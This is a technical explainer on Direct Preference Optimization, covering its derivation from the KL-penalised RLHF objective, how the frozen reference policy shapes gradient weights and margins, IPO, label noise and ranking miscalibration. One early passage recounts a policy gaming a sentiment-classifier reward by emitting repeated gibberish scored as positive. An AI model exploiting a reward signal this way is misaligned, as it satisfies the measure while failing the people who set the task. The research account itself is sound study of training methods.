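# The fixed reference policy in Direct Preference Optimization, and what goes wrong as the trained policy moves away from it

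## Preference pairs, the reference policy and how DPO is derived

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler way to reach the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF uses a separate model to score answers, then a training loop, often unstable, to raise those scores. DPO replaces both steps with a single loss function that takes a few lines of code.

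DPO uses two copies of a language model. One is the policy, which changes during training. The other is the reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the model from which training starts. DPO scores each answer by how much more probable it is under the policy than under the reference. This comparison is meant to keep the policy close to the starting model. But the policy still moves away from the reference during training, and researchers disagree about whether this does harm, what causes the harm, and whether to fix it by changing the data, the reference or the penalty that links the two models.

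Developers still use DPO. In *Lecture 6* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, all from 2025, among the models trained with DPO or a closely related method. Lambert thinks DPO produces a solid model but not the best one.

### The probability of an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

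$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where x is the prompt, y the answer, and y_t its token at position t. The letter π stands for "policy", the word in reinforcement learning for a rule that gives the probability of each action. Here the action is the answer.

Products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, so people usually take logarithms (natural ones here), which turn the product into a sum. Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. Its probability is 0.04 and its log-probability is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.92 = −3.22. An answer of a hundred tokens at 0.5 each has a log-probability of about −69. Because log-probability depends so much on length, its absolute value is a poor measure of quality, and most of what follows concerns differences between two log-probabilities.

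A model that has only been pretrained continues text in the manner of its training corpus. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it further on examples of the task done well, raising the log-probability of each example. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) did this with about 123,000 Reddit posts and the summaries their posters had written. The resulting model produces the right kind of text and usually becomes the reference. However, the paper points out that SFT penalizes all errors alike. In principle, it penalizes inventing a fact no more than choosing a different synonym, and the model learns to imitate the poor examples along with the good.

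### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Comparisons between answers supply the missing information. A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen answer y_w ("winning") and a rejected answer y_l ("losing"). In one example from Stiennon and colleagues, the prompt is a post by a 20-year-old who wants tips for a first date at the beach. One model's summary mentions a date with a girl the writer met a few days ago, while another model's summary mentions the first date, the bicycle ride and the writer's nerves. A labeller given two such summaries has to pick the one that better conveys the post to somebody who cannot read it.

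Choices between responses are more reliable than scores, even though scores seem more informative. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but two good labellers would often use the scale differently, and scores drifted as the labellers got used to the output of a changing model. People still often disagree when making choices. In the summarisation project, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

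Since the same pair can get different verdicts, it makes sense to model the probability of a verdict. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate chess players, assumes that each answer has a hidden numerical quality, its reward r(x, y), and that

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where ≻ means "is preferred to" and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

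Only the difference between the two responses' rewards affects which one is predicted to be preferred. Rewards of 2 and 1 predict the same choices as rewards of 12 and 11, so no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level of a reward. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

The next step in RLHF is to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over the pairs, which makes the observed choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model.

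### KL divergence and the penalised objective

One way to use a reward model is to train the policy only to write answers that score highly. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy this way to continue excerpts from books, using a classifier of positive tone as the reward. In every sample they print from this run, the policy wrote the same string, which begins "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily". The classifier gave it a 99.97% probability of being positive. Adding a bonus for randomness produced different gibberish with the same score.

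The remedy was a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and its measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same set of answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

This is how much more probable P makes an answer than Q does, averaged over answers drawn from P. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

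It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because the order matters. Take a prompt with just two possible answers, A and B. The reference gives each 0.5, and the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Then

- KL(policy ‖ reference) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37
- KL(reference ‖ policy) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

The gap widens as the policy becomes more extreme. If the policy gives A a probability of 0.999, the value with the policy first is 0.69 and can hardly rise further, while the value with the reference first is 2.76 and has no upper limit. With the policy first, the penalty is small when the policy abandons an answer that was likely under the reference, but large when it gives real probability to an answer that was nearly impossible under the reference. Lambert, in *Lecture 10* of the same course, describes the penalty in RLHF in these terms and adds that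 supervised fine-tuning minimises the other order, with the data first. That explains why a fine-tuned model spreads its probability over all its examples, including the bad ones.

The RLHF objective puts the policy first:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of answers that the policy itself writes to prompts from the dataset D. The second subtracts a penalty equal to β times the policy's distance from the reference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, in practice, the training program usually spreads this penalty over the tokens of the answer and adds the reward at the end.

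The literature gives two main reasons for the penalty. The first is that a reward model learns from a limited range of text, and its scores are unreliable outside that range. Stiennon and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep the policy's output close to what the reward model had seen. They also wanted it to preserve variety, which is the second reason. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) develops this reason further, explaining that a policy trained only to maximize reward collapses onto whichever answer scores highest. In the gibberish experiment, a bonus for variety did not bring back readable English, which suggests that the first reason mattered more there. For Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty was also part of the task. Their labellers judged only style, and staying close to the reference was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic.

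### From the objective to the optimal policy

Rafailov and colleagues start from this same objective and ask which policy maximises it. Take a single prompt. The quantity to maximise is the average, over answers from π, of r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum, and because r/β is the logarithm of e^(r/β), the two terms fold into one fraction:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

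This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It isn't one, because its values over all answers do not add up to 1. Call their sum Z(x), the normalising constant, and divide by it to get

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The expression to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimal policy. It is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

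The two-answer case shows what β does. Suppose the reference gives A and B 50% each, and A has reward 1 and B has reward 0. The optimal policy gives A 52% with β = 10, 73% with β = 1, and 99.995% with β = 0.1. A larger β therefore keeps the optimal policy closer to the reference. This report uses that convention throughout, but some papers define the coefficient the other way round. The letter also varies, and *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses η.

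The reference matters as much as β. Suppose that it had given the better answer, A, only 1%. With β = 1 the optimal policy raises this to 2.7% and leaves B with the rest. That is no failure of training. The objective asks for the odds of A against B to grow by a factor of e^((r_A − r_B)/β), whatever they were to begin with, and it does not ask for the better answer to come out ahead. (With β = 0.1 it would, at 99.6%.)

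Ziegler and colleagues had written down this form of the optimal policy before 2023 and used it to check how close their training came to the optimum. Nobody could compute the policy in full, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Their continuations were 24 tokens long, with a vocabulary of 50,257, so there were about 10^113 possible continuations. They estimated the optimum by sampling from the reference policy and reweighting the samples, but even that took too much computation once the optimal policy was far from the reference.

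### The constant cancels

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Any reward can thus be read off its own optimal policy, up to the troublesome constant. But Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same for both. Substitution removes it:

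$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho^{*}(y_w) - \beta \log \rho^{*}(y_l)\big)$$

where ρ\*(y) is the optimal policy's probability of the answer y divided by the reference's. The probability of a human choice now depends only on two language models. The last step is to replace the unknown π\* with the policy in training, π_θ (θ being its adjustable parameters), and adjust it to make the observed choices as probable as possible. RLHF fits its reward model by the same procedure, but DPO applies it directly to the policy. The quantity β log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) is the implicit reward of an answer.

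Rafailov and colleagues prove that dropping log Z(x) doesn't narrow the range of rewards that the method can express. Two rewards whose difference depends only on the prompt predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy, and each family of such rewards contains exactly one that has the form of an implicit reward.

Three names make the loss easier to read:

- The policy margin is log π_θ(y_w | x) − log π_θ(y_l | x), the lead of the chosen answer under the policy.
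- The reference margin is the same difference under the reference, a fixed number for each pair.
- The relative margin is the policy margin minus the reference margin.

The DPO loss for one pair is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \times \text{relative margin}\big)$$

and training minimises its average over the dataset. Say the reference gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −40, a reference margin of −2. The policy starts as a copy, so the relative margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Later the policy has the two answers at −41 and −45. Its margin is 4, the relative margin is 6, and with β = 0.1 the loss has fallen to 0.44. The implicit rewards are 0.1 and −0.5. The further the relative margin rises, the less the pair still pushes the policy.

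Because the reference never changes, a program can compute its log-probabilities once and store them, which Lambert estimates cuts peak memory by about half. The reference then enters training only as one stored number per pair. RLHF compares the policy with the reference on answers the policy has just written, whereas DPO compares them only on the answers in the dataset and has no separate KL term in its loss. Some recent reinforcement learning recipes remove the restraint on the policy by setting β to zero, but this would not work in DPO because the loss would then be the same for every policy.

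Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts. On the summarisation task, GPT-4 as judge preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. In their standard procedure, the reference model generates the answers that people then compare. Only the simplest of their three tasks, writing film reviews with a positive tone, used answers from the reference model, and a sentiment classifier rather than a person picked the better one. For summarisation, the summaries being compared came from a different model trained in a similar way. For dialogue, the answers came from an unknown model, so the researchers fine-tuned a model on the preferred answers and used it as the reference, hoping it would be close to the unknown one.

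### What the derivation assumes

The algebra is exact, but the maximisation is over all possible distributions, so the result applies to a real network only if some setting of its parameters reproduces π\* or comes very near it. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* states the problem more cautiously, as a search for the best policy within a given class.

People's choices must also follow the Bradley-Terry model, with a single hidden reward behind them. The dataset must be a sample of those choices that is large and varied enough to determine the implicit reward of every answer the policy might give, including answers that appear in no pair. The reference policy must give every answer a probability above zero, because otherwise the ratio is undefined. Language models formally meet this last condition, though the probabilities can be very small.

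If all of this holds, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is the policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward. This result describes only the end point of training, not the path to it or how far along that path a real run on a finite dataset will be when it stops.

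## What the frozen reference does during training

Training lowers the loss in small steps, each based on the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter of the network. The reference appears in only one place in the DPO gradient.

### The gradient weight

Call the policy margin m and the reference margin m_ref. The loss for one pair is −log σ(z), where z = β(m − m_ref). The slope of −log σ(z) with respect to z is −σ(−z). The parameters affect z only through m, because m_ref is a stored number, so the chain rule gives

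$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, w\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big], \qquad w = \sigma\big(-\beta\,(m - m_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

A training step moves against the gradient, so the part in square brackets pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The reference affects the step only through the gradient weight w, which lies between 0 and 1 and scales the pair's contribution to the update.

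At the start of training, the policy is a copy of the reference, so m equals m_ref and every pair has a weight of 0.5, whatever its reference margin. A pair's weight falls as its relative margin grows. With β = 0.1, the weight is 0.27 at a relative margin of 10, 0.12 at 20 and 0.007 at 50. If training on other pairs drives the relative margin below zero, the weight rises towards 1.

Rafailov and colleagues say the weight on each pair measures how wrongly the implicit reward orders it. They also tried training without the weight and found that the language model could degenerate. It is therefore useful that the weight shrinks, because pairs the policy has already learned then have less effect on further training.

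The weight is never negative, so as long as a pair's label stays the same, the pair's own term always pushes its margin up. Nothing in the loss pulls the margin back towards the reference. The reference margin only sets how soon the push weakens.

### A worked example

If a pair has a reference margin of −30, the reference gives the rejected answer about ten trillion times the probability of the chosen one. A margin this large can come from small differences, because an average log-probability difference of 0.1 per token adds up to 30 over 300 tokens. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call a pair pessimistic when its reference margin is negative.

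Suppose training with β = 0.1 has raised the policy margin from −30 to −10. The relative margin is then 20, and the weight is σ(−2) = 0.119, less than a quarter of its starting value. The loss on the pair has dropped from 0.69 to 0.13. But the policy generates answers without the reference, and it still makes the rejected answer e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable as the chosen one.

Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. In their example, β is 1 and the margins are −3 for the reference and −1 for the policy. The weight is again 0.119, because it depends only on β times the relative margin, but the policy favours the rejected answer by a factor of only 2.7. A smaller β therefore leaves a larger error at the same weight. With β = 0.01, one of the two values they tried for standard losses, a weight of 0.119 would correspond to margins of −300 and −100.

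"Satisfaction" is slightly too strong, because the training updates from the pair weaken but do not stop. When the policy margin is zero, meaning the two answers are equally probable, the weight is still 0.047. Whether the policy reaches that margin depends on how long training lasts.

### Does a growing KL penalty take over the loss?

A common alternative explanation of DPO's slowdown is that the KL penalty β log(π_θ/π_ref) grows as the policy improves, "eventually dominating the loss and preventing further improvement" (Roitman, 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*). In a list of pitfalls in the same chapter, Roitman also warns that if the reference is too far from the policy, the KL term dominates and gradients vanish.

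The DPO loss has no KL term that could dominate. The quantity Roitman calls a penalty is the implicit reward, and the loss falls as it grows for the chosen answer. In the worked example, the policy had moved far from the reference on that pair, and the loss had fallen by four fifths. The same chapter recommends storing the reference's log-probabilities and removing the reference model from memory, so that the reference contributes only a constant for each pair.

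The explanation does fit reinforcement learning with an explicit penalty. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, work out how the margin moves in that case, for two answers with rewards r_w and r_l:

$$\frac{dm}{dt} \;\propto\; (r_w - r_l) - \beta\,(m - m_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term pushes the policy away from the reference with constant strength, while the second pulls it back more strongly the further it has moved. With a reward lead of 2 and β = 0.1, they balance at a relative margin of 20. If the policy moves further than that, the penalty brings it back. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which describes a long training run on reasoning tasks with a KL term in the loss, reports that this term "may increasingly dominate the loss" and shrink the updates. Its remedy is to periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy.

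*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) gives an account of DPO that matches its gradient. The paper uses preference pairs arranged in stages to train models that handle images and text. In the late stages, a fixed reference may give the chosen answer almost no probability. Once the policy learns to produce that answer, the relative margin becomes very large, the logistic function flattens and the gradient vanishes.

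Training slows down under both accounts, which may be why people mix them up. But a penalty that grows until it cancels the push to widen the margin would eventually stop the margin from growing, while a weight that shrinks but stays positive sets no such limit.

### When the labels always agree

The opposite worry, that DPO restrains the policy too little, has more theory behind it. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider an answer that people prefer to another every time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference of 100% requires an infinite reward difference. The optimal policy multiplies the reference's odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by e^((r_w − r_l)/β). An infinite difference divided by any β is still infinite, so the rejected answer ends up with probability zero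 however large β is.

Few real preferences are that one-sided, but a dataset can easily make them look so. Suppose 80% of people would prefer the first of two answers. Three labellers will all choose it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and the observed preference will then be 100%. With a single labeller per pair, the observed preference is always 100% for one answer. An answer that appears once and loses has lost every comparison it was in, so the optimum gives it probability zero too.

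RLHF starts from the same data, so it ought to have the same problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think it is protected because people regularise the reward model in practice, which keeps the reward differences finite so that the KL penalty can balance them. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this protection. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) also says that DPO can lose effective KL regularisation when preferences are nearly deterministic, which is nearly the opposite of the claim that the penalty takes over.

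To show the effect, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained tiny policies over three answers, a, b and c, on three comparisons in which a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put all the probability on a for every penalty coefficient they tried. These toy problems involve no language model, and the training runs are far longer relative to the data than anybody would use for a real one. They point out that early stopping also limits the policy, and people usually do stop DPO early. Yuan and colleagues train every model for a single pass over the data, and Roitman recommends the same because DPO "overfits fast".

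### A finite target: the IPO loss

Their alternative is identity preference optimisation (IPO). The general objective in their paper rewards the policy for some function of the probability that people prefer its answers, minus a KL penalty. With DPO, that function is the log-odds, which goes to infinity as the probability approaches 1. IPO uses the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1, so the penalty always has something finite to balance. The resulting loss for one pair is, up to a constant factor,

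$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(m - m_{\mathrm{ref}} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

where τ is the coefficient of the KL penalty, the role that β plays in DPO. Below a relative margin of 1/(2τ) this loss pushes the margin up, and above it the loss pulls the margin down. Take two answers that the reference makes equally likely, one of which always wins. The optimal policy under IPO gives the winner a probability of 62% with τ = 1 and 99.3% with τ = 0.1. DPO's optimum gives it 100% in both cases.

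IPO therefore contains the pull that the common explanation attributes to DPO. Roitman says that the margin in DPO stabilises around 1/(2β), which is IPO's target. But with β = 0.1 that would be a relative margin of 5, where DPO's weight is 0.38, still three quarters of its initial value, and the pair's gradient still favours a wider margin.

On a pessimistic pair, holding the policy close to the reference can leave it favoring the rejected answer. In the worked example, IPO with τ = 0.1 has a target policy margin of −25, where the rejected answer is still about 72 billion times as probable as the chosen one. If the policy had already reached −10, IPO would push it back toward −25.

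IPO also constrains the policy only partly. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits its squared loss with keeping the ratio between two answers' probabilities close to the reference's ratio, which DPO's loss does not do on a finite dataset. But *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that this controls only the ratio. Two answers' probabilities could fall from 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.003 and 0.002 without changing the loss, while the rest of the probability moved to answers that nobody had compared. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar example in their appendix. Their proof that the solution is unique assumes that the data cover every answer the policy could give.

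### How the margins grow

Xu and colleagues turn these arguments about end points into equations for the path. They simplify heavily: two possible answers, one pair, and infinitely small training steps. The relative margin Δ then obeys, with a suitable unit of time,

$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta) \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad u + \log u = \beta^2 t + C, \quad u = e^{\beta\Delta}$$

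Eventually u is much larger than log u, so the margin Δ is roughly (1/β) log(β²t). The margin has no upper limit, but each doubling of training time adds only about 0.69/β, or about 7 when β = 0.1. Under IPO, the relative margin instead converges exponentially to 1/(2τ).

According to the solution, the policy margin in the worked example takes 839 units of time to rise from −30 to −10 and another 1,370 to rise from −10 to zero, so the last third of the distance takes longer than the first two thirds.

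The solution also shows that when the labels always agree, β affects how fast the relative margin grows but not its limit, which is infinite. After 100,000 units of time, the margin is 69 with β = 0.1 and 20 with β = 0.5. Early in training, the larger β gives the larger margin, because β also multiplies the gradient and so increases the step size. This may be why Roitman describes a large β as aggressive in one place and very conservative in another.

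To test the equations, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on correct and incorrect solutions to 500 mathematics problems. After 2,000 steps, the DPO margin was 1,540, while the IPO margin hovered around 5, the predicted value for τ = 0.1. On three other datasets, the DPO margin reached between 160 and 465, and the IPO margin stayed below 9. Across six more models, the margins were 204 to 629 for DPO and 0.5 to 7.2 for IPO. These results are hard to reconcile with the explanation that a penalty in DPO stops the margin from growing.

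The evidence for the logarithmic shape is weaker. The predicted curve accounts for 85% of the variation in the 2,000-step run (R² = 0.85). In runs with more answers per prompt, a logarithmic curve fit better than a straight line with 4 and 16 answers but worse with 8, and each comparison used six measurements. The size of the DPO margin also varies a lot with the random seed. Four runs that differed only in their seed had DPO margins of 152, 348, 785 and 2,219 after 1,000 steps, while the IPO margins were all between 4.9 and 7.1.

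The equation for a single pair also can't account for a margin above 1,000. With β = 0.1, a pair with a relative margin of 1,000 has a weight below 10⁻⁴³, so it contributes almost nothing to training and something else must keep raising its margin. Pairs share the network's parameters, so a step taken for one pair can change the margins of others. The Adam optimiser, which the experiments used, also enlarges steps when gradients are small. Xu and colleagues allow for both effects. They claim that DPO's margin grows without limit and ever more slowly, but they don't claim to predict how fast it grows.

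Because all pairs share the model's parameters, training on some pairs can also lower the margin of another. In a run on 11,600 problems, 4 of 50 tracked pairs had margins that rose above 100 under standard DPO and then fell below it again. These drops came from training on other pairs, not from the reference.

### Disagreement as the restraint

The picture changes when some labels contradict the others. Suppose a fraction ε of the labels on a pair are flipped. The correct labels push the margin up with a weight of σ(−βΔ), and the flipped ones push it down with a weight of σ(βΔ). Each side counts in proportion to its share of the labels. Since the two weights add up to 1, the net push simplifies to

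$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt} = \beta\,\big[\sigma(-\beta\Delta) - \varepsilon\big]$$

This is zero at

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

If 11.9% of the labels in the worked example are flipped, the margin stops changing at a relative margin of 20. At that point, each correct label has a weight of 0.119 and each flipped label has a weight of 0.881. Since 88.1% of the labels are correct and 11.9% are flipped, their opposing effects cancel. IPO has a finite target even without flipped labels, and flipping a fraction ε of the labels lowers that target from 1/(2τ) to (1 − 2ε)/(2τ).

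Xu and colleagues call the change in DPO a phase transition and describe noise as an implicit form of regularisation. The formula can be read more simply as the optimum of the KL-penalised objective from which DPO was derived. If 88.1% of people prefer an answer, Bradley-Terry gives it a reward lead of log(0.881/0.119) = 2. Dividing by β = 0.1 gives 20, the same value at which reinforcement learning with an explicit penalty would stop. DPO applies the original objective's KL restraint only through disagreement in the labels, so the restraint disappears if the labels never disagree.

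This also means that the policy in the worked example could already be optimal. If about 12% of people really do prefer the rejected answer, the optimal relative margin is 20, which leaves the policy still favouring that answer by a factor of 22,000. If the 12% are labelling mistakes, the margin stops at 20 only because of those mistakes. Roitman describes a variant, Robust DPO, that subtracts the expected contribution of flipped labels from the loss. When the assumed error rate is right, the average loss is the same as with clean labels, so correcting for the noise also removes the finite stopping point.

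In the experiments, flipping labels did limit the margin, but not to the value the formula gives with the β used in training. Xu and colleagues replace β with an effective value, β/4.4, fitted to the run without flipped labels and then kept fixed.

| Flipped labels | Formula with β = 0.1 | Formula with β/4.4 | Measured DPO margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no limit | no limit | 1,041 |
| 5% | 29 | 130 | 114 |
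| 10% | 22 | 97 | 97 |
| 20% | 14 | 61 | 64 |

The formula agrees well with the results when the constant is fitted, but the same constant does not apply in other settings. On the larger sets of problems it was β/1.9. The paper attributes this to the amount of data and argues that the effective value should get closer to β as the dataset grows. A further experiment used 60,000 pairs and a loss that imitates flipped labels without a reference, so it ought to have needed an even smaller correction. Its margins were 25 to 35 times larger than the formula's, for instance 832 against 29. The paper says this is consistent with the trend, but it goes in the opposite direction. The ordering does hold up, since more disagreement gave a smaller margin every time.

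### Does a stale reference weaken the gradient further?

According to a proposition on "gradient decay under staleness" in an appendix to the same paper, the DPO gradient weakens both because the policy's own margin grows and because the frozen reference becomes stale, whereas only the first cause applies to a method without a reference. If this were right, it would be a direct argument against freezing the reference.

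The proof does not distinguish DPO from SimPO, the reference-free method in the comparison. The DPO weight is σ(−β(m − m_ref)), which goes to zero as the policy's margin m grows. Since m_ref is constant, the weight changes only with m. SimPO also subtracts a constant from the policy's margin, though it uses the same constant for every pair. Elsewhere in the appendix, Xu and colleagues write that the reference shifts the initial condition without changing the form of the solution. But every pair starts at a relative margin (m − m_ref) of zero, so an isolated pair's relative margin follows the same curve over time whatever its reference margin is.

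Comparing the DPO weight with σ(−βm), the weight the same loss would have with m_ref set to zero, isolates the effect of the reference. At the same policy margin, the DPO weight is lower only if m_ref is negative. In the worked example, the DPO weight is 0.119, and the weight without the reference is 0.731. Without the reference, the policy margin would rise from −30 to zero in 395 units of time instead of 2,209. If the reference margin is instead +30 and the policy margin is +50, the DPO weight is again 0.119, but the weight without the reference is only 0.007. DPO takes 839 units of time to move the policy margin from 30 to 50, while the loss without the reference takes about 13,000.

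A frozen reference therefore weakens the push on pessimistic pairs, where the reference favors the rejected response, and strengthens it on the rest. This happens from the first step, and the size of the effect depends on the reference margin, not on the reference's age. Yuan and colleagues found that about 45% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, were pessimistic even under a reference that had already been through preference training. On the other 55% or so, a frozen reference strengthens the push. Refreshing the reference resets the relative margin to zero, which restores the weight on every pair, including those the policy has already learned.

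Xu and colleagues also claim a benefit for the frozen reference, reporting that SimPO diverges from it 82 times more than DPO does. During training on 500 problems, SimPO's divergence grew 214-fold and DPO's grew 2.6-fold, and 82 is the ratio of those two growth factors. Because a growth factor depends on the starting value as well as the final one, the ratio doesn't measure how much further SimPO moved. The same calculation gives about 180 on the full set of mathematics problems and about 18 on an easier set. Besides dropping the reference, SimPO divides each log-probability by the length of the answer and adds a target margin, and either change could affect how far the policy moves. A fair test of the reference would train DPO twice, once with the stored reference margins and once with those margins set to zero.

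The margin can also grow without the policy diverging further from the reference. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) measured the KL divergence from the reference during a variant of DPO, averaged over eight seeds. The divergence per token rose from 0.022 to 0.083 as the margin grew from about 1 to about 5, then was 0.082 at a margin of about 7. That variant divides by length and keeps a supervised fine-tuning term in the loss, which may have held the policy in place. The measurement also covers reference answers from only one task.

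## What becomes miscalibrated as the policy moves

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Papers on DPO use "miscalibrated", and the looser word "mismatch", for at least three different comparisons. Some compare how the implicit reward ranks two answers with how the policy ranks them. Others compare the preference probability implied by the relative margin with how often people prefer the answer. Still others compare the trained model's confidence in its answers to questions with how often those answers are right. A change in training can improve the agreement in one comparison and worsen it in another, and distance from the reference does not affect all three in the same way.

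### When the implicit reward and the policy rank a pair differently

The implicit reward ranks the chosen answer first when the relative margin is above zero, while the policy does so when its own margin is above zero. On the pair with a reference margin of −30, the implicit reward is therefore right and the policy wrong at any policy margin between −30 and 0. The reverse happens when, for example, the reference margin is 30 and the policy margin is 20.

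In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) express the same condition as a threshold on the loss. The policy ranks a pair correctly exactly when the loss on that pair is no higher than −log σ(−β m_ref). With β = 0.1, the loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.31 if the reference margin is −10, to 0.049 if it is −30, and to 0.000045 if it is −100. The threshold follows from the definition of the loss, so it is not evidence of how often training reaches it.

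Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue preferences, three times each, and followed a sample of 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, when validation loss reached its lowest point, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mainly because the margins widened on pairs that were already in the right order. Ranking accuracy, the share of pairs on which the policy gives the chosen answer the higher probability, improved substantially only long after validation loss had started to rise.

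Released models do no better. On validation pairs from the AlpacaFarm dataset, ranking accuracy was 42% for the DPO versions of Zephyr 7B and Tulu 2 7B and 40% for Gemma 7B IT and Llama 2 7B Chat. (Dividing log-probabilities by answer length brings all four to 53% or 54%.)

Even a perfectly trained policy would not always reach 100% accuracy, because its optimal margin still includes the reference margin. For the pair with a reference margin of −30, at β = 0.1, more than 95% of people would have to prefer the chosen answer before the optimal policy preferred it too. Chen and colleagues calculated the ideal accuracy for the four models over a range of β values. The median was between 93% and 99%, more than 50 percentage points above the measured accuracy. These ideal figures are probably too high. When all the raters of a pair agreed, the calculation uses a preference share just below 100%,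 which makes the optimal margin very large, even though a few raters can easily agree by chance.

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) measured both rankings while varying β. They trained a Mistral 7B model and Tulu 2 7B on UltraFeedback and tested them on held-out pairs.

| β | Mistral, implicit reward | Mistral, policy | Tulu 2, implicit reward | Tulu 2, policy |
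|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 50.0% | 43.5% | 50.0% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 77.3% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 77.8% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 76.6% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Before training, the implicit reward is zero for every answer, so its 50% accuracy only reflects ties. After training, the accuracy of the implicit reward hardly depends on β, while the policy's own accuracy rises by more than 20 percentage points as β falls from 0.1 to 0.005. At β = 0.1, the Mistral policy is still no better than chance.

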